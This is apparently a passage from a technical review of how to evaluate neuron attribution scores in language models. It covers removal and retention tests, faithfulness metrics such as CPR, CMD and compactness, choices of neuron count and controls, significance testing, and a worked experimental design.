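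They found a similar problem with DiFair, a set of sentences, some of which contain a clue to someone's gender. Removing only the top ten neurons reduced the gap between the likeliest masculine and feminine words from 45.6 to 40.3 percentage points in the 49 sentences with a clue. In the 63 sentences without one, where a smaller gap would be an improvement, the gap fell only from 6.5 to 5.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

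In the main test, the probabilities of the three words always add up to 100%, so they measure only how the words compare with each other. If the removal had moved most of the model's probability to unrelated words, these figures might not have changed. Checking for general damage requires the model's full probability distribution, or at least the three words' combined share of it.

### When the predicted token stays the same

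Removing a component can change probabilities substantially without changing the model's answer. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai and colleagues' search for knowledge neurons to grammar in BERT, specifically to whether "this", "that", "these" and "those" agree with the noun that follows. The search found the same neuron in layer 9 for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those", and a single neuron in layer 10 for most pairings with "this" or "that".

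Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "these", "two" and "several" less likely, made most singular words more likely, and barely affected words that go with either. This is good evidence of a specific effect, especially since the search had used only four words. But removing the neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with singular nouns ("scattered rioting") but more often precedes plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects word frequencies at least partly, not only a rule of grammar.

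Despite these shifts, BERT rarely changed its answer. For pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", it chose the correct word every time before the edit and in 94.8% of cases afterward. On three related sets of sentences, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points.

Niu and colleagues plotted the probability shifts in a way that can make them look larger than they are. They divided each change by the smaller of the two probabilities, so a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as −100%, and a fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 as −9,900%. Neither fall necessarily changes which token is most probable.

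They argue that effects this small do not support the claim that the neurons store knowledge, because the rest of the model still determines the final prediction. They also cite Yao and colleagues (2023), who tried to use knowledge neurons to replace facts. The edited models gave the intended new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the set of facts.

This is a strong objection to the idea that a few neurons contain a fact, but a weaker one to the scores used to find them. A score can identify the most influential neurons even if no small group controls the answer. Suppose removing one neuron reduces the correct token's logit difference from 5 to 2. The token was about 148 times as likely as its competitor and is now about seven times as likely, so it still comes first. A count of changed answers would not include this effect. A test that removes only a few neurons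 therefore needs a graded measure. The share of changed answers is a useful second figure because it shows how much the effect matters in practice.

### Removing components or keeping only those

A removal test shows whether the model needs the selected components when everything else runs normally, while a retention test shows whether those components are enough when the experimenter replaces everything else. The two results differ whenever components interact, not only when they are redundant. For example, if a computation requires two neurons, removing either one stops it, but keeping only one is not enough to perform it.

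A large fall in the target token's probability in a removal test is evidence that the prediction depends on the selected components, though general damage to the model may have caused it. General damage is unlikely to explain a good result in a retention test, because a damaged model would probably not recover a preference for the right answer by accident. But the kept set may include neurons that every prediction needs, so a good result does not show that the set is specific to the task. It also does not show that the intact model relies on this set, because a different set might have worked just as well.

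Retention tests also take the model much further from its normal state. Removing ten neurons leaves the inputs to most others nearly unchanged. When 200 are kept and hundreds of thousands are replaced, the 200 respond to a residual stream made largely of replacement values. The evidence is strongest when the same set of neurons passes both the removal and retention tests, as did the roughly 200 that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement.

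### Faithfulness, CPR and CMD

Researchers usually report retention tests as faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues define it as

faithfulness = (m(kept) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

Here m is a measure of the model's output. m(kept) is its value when only the selected components keep their original activations, m(none) is its value when the experimenter replaces every component's activation, and m(all) is its value in the intact model. Faithfulness is 0 when m(kept) equals m(none) and 1 when m(kept) equals m(all).

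The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark takes the replacement values from a second prompt with a different correct answer, and m is the logit of the original prompt's answer minus the logit of the second prompt's answer. Suppose m is 4 for the intact model and m(none), its value when everything is replaced, is −4. If keeping only a certain set of components gives an m of 2, that set has a faithfulness of (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.75. A faithfulness of 0.5 here means that the two logits are equal. If the replacement values were instead neutral averages that made m(none) about 0, a faithfulness of 0.5 would mean that half the original logit difference remained.

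Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used faithfulness for two different purposes. Some want the components that help the model give the right answer. Others want all the components that affect the answer, including harmful ones, so that the selected set behaves like the full model. The benchmark therefore has two summaries, both computed from faithfulness at ten set sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the model:

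- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, so 0 is best.

The example below uses only four sizes. The area between each pair of adjacent sizes is the gap between them times the average of the two heights.

| Ranking | Faithfulness at 1% | At 10% | At 50% | At 100% | CPR | CMD |
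|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.85 | 0.94 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.74 |

Ranking A nearly reproduces the model's behaviour with 1% of its components. Ranking B does poorly at that size, but at 50% it leaves out components that reduce the model's preference for the right answer, so that preference grows to three times its original strength. B has the best CPR by a wide margin but does worse than the random order on CMD. If faithfulness never rises above 1, CPR and CMD add up to almost exactly 1 and rank methods identically, so they can disagree only when some set of components outperforms the full model.

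The benchmark covers four tasks: choosing between two names, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. A mask-learning method was competitive on CMD but less so on CPR, because it was trained to keep the model's predictions unchanged, while CPR rewards a stronger preference than the original model's.

Results also depend on how the benchmark counts size. Keeping a component counts as keeping all the connections that lead out of it, so methods that select whole components reach the size limit sooner than those that select connections. In Llama-3.1-8B on the two-name task, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.01 when it ranked connections and 0.29 when it ranked components. This gap is weak evidence of how accurately the method scores connections or components.

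*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding important components and connections. One team averaged the scores of four existing methods and got the strongest CPR results. Another discarded connections whose scores changed sign when it resampled the prompts, and got especially strong CMD results. For GPT-2 on the two-name task, the first method scored 2.43 on CPR and 0.03 on CMD, and the second scored 1.89 and 0.02. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly won, because the best one seems to depend on the measure.

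A CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 cannot describe the same curve, because if faithfulness averages 2.43, its average distance from 1 must be at least 1.43. The two figures presumably come from different sets of connections, one chosen by signed scores to find helpful connections and the other by absolute scores to find influential ones, as in Edin and colleagues' tests of GIM. A method that does well on both measures has therefore not found one set that both strengthens the right answer and matches the model.

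### Criticisms of CPR and a proposed alternative

MAttr, the learned ranking, had its largest lead on the area score CPR. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which introduced MAttr, nevertheless identifies two flaws in CPR. First, the logit difference is unbounded, so very high faithfulness at some sizes can compensate for poor faithfulness at others, as it does for ranking B. CMD avoids this by penalising values above 1. Second, errors can cancel across prompts, and CMD can miss these too. If a set doubles the model's preference on half the prompts and has a faithfulness of 0 on the rest, its average faithfulness can still be 1.

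Second, large sets dominate the score. The ten sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but CPR measures area on a linear scale. The four sizes up to 1% together carry 1.4% of the weight, while the two largest, 50% and 100%, carry 65%. A random order therefore scores about 0.25, only because faithfulness rises from around 0 at half the model to 1 at the full model. CMD has the same problem because it uses the same scale. A ranking whose faithfulness stays at 0 until half the model and then rises to 1 has a CMD of 0.75, and the benchmark's random rankings scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

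Both summaries are therefore poorly suited to judging a test of a few neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, even the smallest set, 0.1%, would contain about 459 feed-forward neurons. A ranking could misorder the ten most important neurons, or leave several of them out of its top ten, without changing its score.

*Matryoshka attribution* proposes compactness as an alternative. At each size, it counts the share of prompts on which the kept set still gives the first answer a higher logit than the second. It then averages these shares over set sizes on a logarithmic scale:

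compactness = Σ (log kᵢ₊₁ − log kᵢ) × (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁)/2, divided by (log of the largest k − log of the smallest k)

Here k is the number of components kept and s is the share of prompts. Suppose that with 1% of the components kept, ranking A gets 80% of prompts right and ranking B gets 20%, and that both get every prompt right at the larger sizes. A's compactness is 0.95 and B's is 0.80, so A now comes first. The range from 1% to 10% makes up half of the compactness score, compared with about a tenth of the area for CPR.

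The two measures also disagree in practice. Older mask-learning methods trained for a single set size do well on CPR but have lower compactness than attribution patching. A stronger penalty for keeping components improves their compactness but lowers their CPR. A researcher who reports only CPR could therefore make a method look better by tuning it for large sets.

Compactness has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how strongly the model prefers an answer. *Matryoshka attribution* acknowledges an argument from Makelov and colleagues (2024) that the logit difference can detect partial effects too small to change the answer. If adding a neuron to the kept set raises the logit difference from −3 to −1 on every prompt, faithfulness improves but compactness stays the same. Compactness also compares only two answers, so a set can score well even if the model gives both almost no probability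 and would output something else.

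## How prompts, positions and the number of neurons change the ranking

Before removing anything, an experimenter must choose the prompts, the token positions at which to compute scores, a rule for turning scores into a list of neurons, and the length of that list. Researchers often describe these choices in a sentence or two, although any of them can determine which attribution score performs best.

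### How far down the list

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* examines how Pythia-1B, a 16-layer model, learns to continue phrases such as "The guard near the doctors" with a singular verb. The study ranked neurons by relevance patching (RelP) on 400 pairs of phrases that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, then changed the method and ranked them again.

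| Rankings compared | Shared among the top 50 | Shared among the top 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| RelP with and without the gradient through later feed-forward layers | 42 | 356 |
| RelP measured from zero and from the paired phrase | 50 | 944 |
| RelP and eight-step integrated gradients | 44 | not reported |

Two random lists of 1,024 neurons would share about eight. The two versions in the first row share more than that, so they are still related at that length, although most of the neurons on one list are missing from the other.

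Two lists of 1,024 neurons can have similar effects even if they share only a third of their neurons. Replacing the neurons in one list and the main attention heads for the task with their average activations eliminated 98% of the model's preference for the right verb, and doing the same with the other list eliminated 95%. A test with that many neurons could therefore barely distinguish the lists. The top 16 neurons in either list accounted for just over half of what all 1,024 added to the effect of the heads.

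Yu and Ananiadou's scores also drop quickly down the ranking. For questions about languages in Llama-7B, the 100 highest-scoring feed-forward neurons have a total log-probability increase of 6.4, and the next 100 add only 1.8. Small errors in a score can therefore reorder the lower part of the list much more easily than the top.

The safest course is to test several values of k, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. A researcher can also report the smallest k that reaches a fixed effect. The Pythia study reported the smallest number of neurons at the subject that passed two tests. Replacing their activations with averages had to halve the preference for the right verb, and replacing them with activations from the paired phrase had to move the preference at least halfway to that phrase's. The number fell from 555 early in training to 31 at the end. With a threshold of 70% instead of 50%, however,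 it rose again at the end of training, so this kind of summary depends on the threshold.

### The whole model or each layer

Yu and Ananiadou took the top ten neurons from the whole model. Shilov and colleagues took the top five from each of 30 layers, leaving out the last two, where importance seemed to be spread over more neurons.

Ranking neurons across the whole model works only if scores from different layers are comparable. Probability increase and log-probability increase differ only in how they compare layers, so a test that removed the top five neurons from each layer would remove the same neurons for both, and the advantage that Yu and Ananiadou found for log-probability increase would disappear. Selecting by layer also means removing neurons from layers that contribute little to the prediction, which reduces the measured effect for a score that correctly ranks those neurons low.

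### Signed and absolute scores

Ranking neurons by the absolute value of their scores puts those that oppose the target token on the same list as those that promote it. One group in Shilov and colleagues' work consists of two neurons in layer 29 of Llama-3.1-8B. After "we could conceivably give", the model's top token is "fractions", with a probability of 21%. Zeroing the two neurons raises that probability to 74%.

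Suppose five neurons contribute +3.0, −2.8, +2.0, −1.9 and +1.0 to the target's log-probability, and that these effects add up. Removing the top three by signed score lowers the log-probability by 6.0. Removing the top three by absolute score lowers it by only 2.2, because one of those three had a negative effect on the target. Measuring the divergence between whole distributions only partly solves this problem, since opposing effects on the same token still cancel within a prompt.

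Opposing neurons are common. On the language questions in Llama-7B, as in GPT2-large, the positive and negative scores of feed-forward neurons nearly cancel. In Pythia-1B, the study's final circuit has 18 neurons, five of which oppose the correct verb. Replacing any one of these five with its average strengthens the preference for the correct verb by 2.7% to 7.0%, and replacing all five strengthens it by 24.7%.

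A test that measures how far the target falls should therefore rank neurons by signed score and remove the most negative ones in a separate run. The coefficient and the weighted norm have no sign, which is a weakness of those scores, so a comparison need not correct for it. But testing activation times gradient with and without its sign would show how much of its advantage comes from the sign.

### Last position or all positions

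In the Pythia study, the largest RelP score was 0.69 at the last position, 0.40 at the subject, 0.24 at the preposition, and 0.03 or less at the two occurrences of "the". Although the last position had the highest score, ten of the 18 neurons in the final circuit act at the subject. The other eight act at the last position, but five of them are opposing neurons, so a search for helpful neurons there could find at most three of the 18.

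The study built this circuit partly by hand and deliberately left out the preposition, so the exact split means little. The broader problem also affects work by Shilov and colleagues, who score and remove neurons only at the last position and acknowledge that this misses groups of neurons that work across positions. For example, in "2+5=", some neurons may process the two numbers before the model reaches the equals sign.

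### One ranking per prompt or one for the dataset

Averaging scores over a dataset favours neurons that help a little on every prompt. For example, if neuron A scores 0.5 on every prompt, and neuron B scores 4 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest, A ranks higher because its average is 0.5 and B's is 0.4. But on the prompts where B scores 4, its score is eight times A's.

Averaging across questions loses more detail on some tasks than on others. For each type of question, Yu and Ananiadou counted the neurons that ranked in the top 300 on more than half of the questions. Llama-7B had 13 such neurons for languages and 95 for months, while GPT2-large had 48 and 137. A shared ranking would therefore lose more detail on the language questions than on the month questions.

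Averaging gradients across prompts also gives more weight to prompts on which the model assigns the target a lower probability. If a neuron adds a little to the target's logit and nothing to the others, its gradient score for log-probability is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the target's probability. This factor is 0.5 when p is 50% and 0.01 when p is 99%. On a single prompt, it scales the scores of all such neurons equally and leaves their order unchanged, but in an average, the prompt at 50% counts 50 times as much as the one at 99%. Dividing each prompt's scores by their total size before averaging removes this imbalance.

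### Which prompts and which answers

Yu and Ananiadou kept only questions on which the correct answer already ranked above other words of the same kind. This filter makes sense for studying what a model knows, but it also affects which attribution scores do well in a removal test. GPT2-large did not rank the answer first on most of these questions, so the top token must have been a different kind of word, such as "the" where the answer was "French". Neurons that promote languages in general would raise "French" relative to "the" as much as neurons that promote French specifically. A score could therefore do well by finding neurons that promote the right kind of answer rather than the correct one. Also measuring the answer's lead over other languages would distinguish these two kinds of neurons.

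The Pythia study evaluated its circuit on 192 pairs, including the ten that the model got wrong. Neither including nor excluding such pairs is always better, but researchers should report results separately by prompt difficulty, because size scores may do well when the model gives its predicted token a probability near 1 and badly when the probability is lower.

Answers of several tokens are harder. The Pythia study used only nouns and verbs that are single tokens, and for quiz questions Shilov and colleagues used the first token of the answer. The log-probability of a two-token answer is a sum:

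log p(answer) = log p(first token) + log p(second token, given the first)

Suppose the answer is "New Delhi", and removing the top-ranked neurons lowers the probability of "New" from 0.4 to 0.3 and that of "Delhi", given "New", from 0.95 to 0.2. The first token's log-probability falls by 0.29 and the second's by 1.56. Testing only the first token would miss most of the effect, including any from removing neurons that distinguish New Delhi from New York. Gradient scores can cover the full answer with one backward pass from the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, whereas vocabulary scores need a separate calculation at each position that predicts an answer token.

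### Always-on neurons and matched controls

Shilov and colleagues found 17 neurons that ranked in their layer's top five on more than 20% of prompts. They call these neurons "always on", although a neuron can meet that threshold without ranking in the top five on most prompts. If the top five were chosen at random, a given neuron would be among them on about 0.03% of prompts. The 17 are the general neurons that they did not remove when they tested groups of neurons.

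Comparison with a uniform random control cannot show whether a score does more than select active neurons in later layers, which should not earn it credit by itself. In Yu and Ananiadou's test, removing 200 attention units and 100 feed-forward neurons at random lowered the mean reciprocal rank by only 0.22% and the answer's probability by 0.14%. A hundred random feed-forward neurons average about three per layer, and most are barely active on the prompt. The top-ranked neurons are more active and lie mainly in the second half of the network.

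Suppose that each of ten selected neurons adds a vector of length 3 to the residual stream, and a typical neuron adds one of length 0.05. If the vectors are at right angles, removing the selected ten changes the stream by about 9.5, and removing a random ten changes it by about 0.16. Removing the selected neurons might do more damage simply because their vectors are 60 times longer.

A matched control removes a different neuron in place of each selected one, chosen from the same layer and adding a vector of similar length on the same prompt. If removing the selected neurons still harms the prediction more, size and depth cannot explain the difference. The match is poor for the weighted norm, whose top neurons are by definition the largest, so the experimenter should report the average vector length in both sets. Shilov and colleagues' shuffled groups match the layer, the group size and how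 often each neuron appears, but not activation size.

### Tuning, compute and held-out prompts

Only some methods have settings to tune. Picking the best of 20 equally good settings would inflate a result by nearly two standard errors on average if the researcher used the same prompts to pick the setting and report the result. In *Matryoshka attribution*, the learned ranking (MAttr) initially did worse on neurons with the Adam optimiser than with plain gradient descent. Raising one of Adam's constants from its default of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² closed the gap. If a weaker competing method had needed a similar adjustment, nobody might have looked for it. The paper reduces this risk by retuning the competing methods instead of copying their published results.

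It also matches compute in the tests of single neurons. MAttr trained for 5,000 steps, attribution patching could use up to 5,000 examples with one backward pass each, and ten-step integrated gradients got 500 examples. Without this matching, a method may do better only because it used more compute. In the Pythia study, scoring one position on 400 examples took about 40 seconds with RelP and two minutes with integrated gradients.

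Held-out prompts protect against overfitting only as far as they differ from the prompts used for ranking. The Pythia study's evaluation phrases were new, but they used the same 16 subject nouns as the ranking prompts. Replacing the circuit's activations with those from the paired phrase moved the model's preference 83% of the way to its preference on that phrase. The figure was similar with new nouns (82%) and new verbs (85%), but it fell to 42% when an adverb was added before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often".

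### Testing the difference between two scores

Results vary far more between prompts than between scores, so a comparison should use the difference between two scores on each prompt. *Matryoshka attribution* uses a two-sided paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test, with a Holm–Bonferroni correction, over the benchmark's subtasks and the competing methods. Its method, MAttr, ranked both components and connections significantly better than every competitor.

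The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. Suppose that on six prompts the fall under score A minus the fall under score B is 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.1. The positive differences have ranks 6, 5, 4 and 2, totaling 17, and the negative ones have ranks 3 and 1, totaling 4. If the scores were equally good and each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time, so these six prompts don't establish which score is better.

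The Holm–Bonferroni correction adjusts for multiple comparisons. With four comparisons, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/4, the next 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and 0.05. The procedure stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

Pairs of prompts from one task support a claim about that task. A claim about similar tasks can instead be based on pairs of task averages, but there are few of these. With five tasks, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so the result would not be significant at the 5% level even if all five differences had the same sign. With twelve tasks, the smallest possible value is 0.0005. Prompts that share words are not fully independent. The 192 Pythia pairs use each noun about 12 times, so an analysis should resample whole nouns instead of single pairs.

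### A worked design

This design compares five scores for feed-forward neurons in GPT2-large and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT2-large is included so that the results can be checked against the published ones, and Llama-3.1-8B because it has gated layers. All sample sizes and margins are illustrative.

1. Collect 1,300 trivia questions with single-token answers. Use 300 for development and 1,000 for the test, and keep questions about the same subject together. Choose 250 test questions from each of four ranges of the intact model's probability for the answer: below 0.1, 0.1 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.9, and above 0.9.
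2. Compute every score at the last position, separately for each prompt. Recompute the final normalisation at each layer for the vocabulary scores, so that no score has a setting left to tune.
3. Take the top k neurons from the whole model, for k = 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000. Name k = 10 as the main test in advance. Repeat that test with the neurons spread evenly over the layers, as far as ten allows.
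4. Remove the neurons at the last position in two ways, by setting their coefficients to zero and by setting them to their averages on the development questions.
5. For each removed set, draw five sets matched for layer and vector length. Also draw five uniform random sets for each prompt and k.
6. Record the fall in the answer's log-probability as the main measure, along with its probability and whether the top token changes. Remove the same neurons on one unrelated prompt to check for general damage.

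Each score needs a version for each kind of removal. If a is the neuron's average coefficient, the versions for zeroing and for averages are:

- coefficient: |m| or |m − a|
- weighted norm: |m| · ||v|| or |m − a| · ||v||
- weighted inverse rank: |m| / rank(w) or |m − a| / rank(w)
- log-probability increase: log p(w | x + mv) − log p(w | x) or log p(w | x + mv) − log p(w | x + av)
- activation times gradient: m × gradient or (m − a) × gradient

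The ranking uses the vector that removal subtracts, mv or (m − a)v, so its sign matters. The gradient is taken of the answer's log-probability.

Excluding the repeat by layer, the design requires about 560,000 runs per model, most of them for the matched controls. At a hundred runs per second, this takes about an hour and a half.

Five scores make ten pairs, and each pair is compared using the difference in the fall on every prompt. Resampling the subjects 10,000 times gives a 95% interval for the average difference, and the Wilcoxon test, corrected for ten comparisons, checks whether the difference is significant. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, the interval extends about 0.09 to either side. In Yu and Ananiadou's results, log-probability increase led the next best score by 0.14 in GPT2-large and 0.34 in Llama-7B, so the design could detect gaps of that size. Two scores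 count as equally good only if the whole interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2, because a non-significant difference may just mean there were too few prompts.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient leads at every k | Effects through later layers matter even for the top few neurons |
| It ties with log-probability increase at k = 10 and leads at k = 1,000 | Direct effects are enough to find the top neurons but not the rest |
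| Weighted inverse rank ties with log-probability increase | The residual stream adds little useful information |
| Coefficient or weighted norm does well only above a probability of 0.9, and also damages unrelated prompts | The score finds neurons that the model needs in general |
| A score's lead disappears when the neurons are spread over layers | The score is better at comparing layers than at comparing neurons within them |
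| The order changes between zero and average replacement | The best score depends on whether constant contributions count |
| No score beats its matched controls | Size and depth explain the damage |

If log-probability increase beats activation times gradient, the cause could be errors in the gradient or interactions between neurons. One way to distinguish them is to remove the 100 highest-ranked neurons under each score, one at a time, and rank them all by exact effect. If removing the top ten in this new ranking together does more damage than removing the top ten under either original score, the gradient errors were the cause. If it does no more damage than removing the top ten by activation times gradient, more accurate scores for single neurons would not help, and the next step would be to search for groups of neurons.
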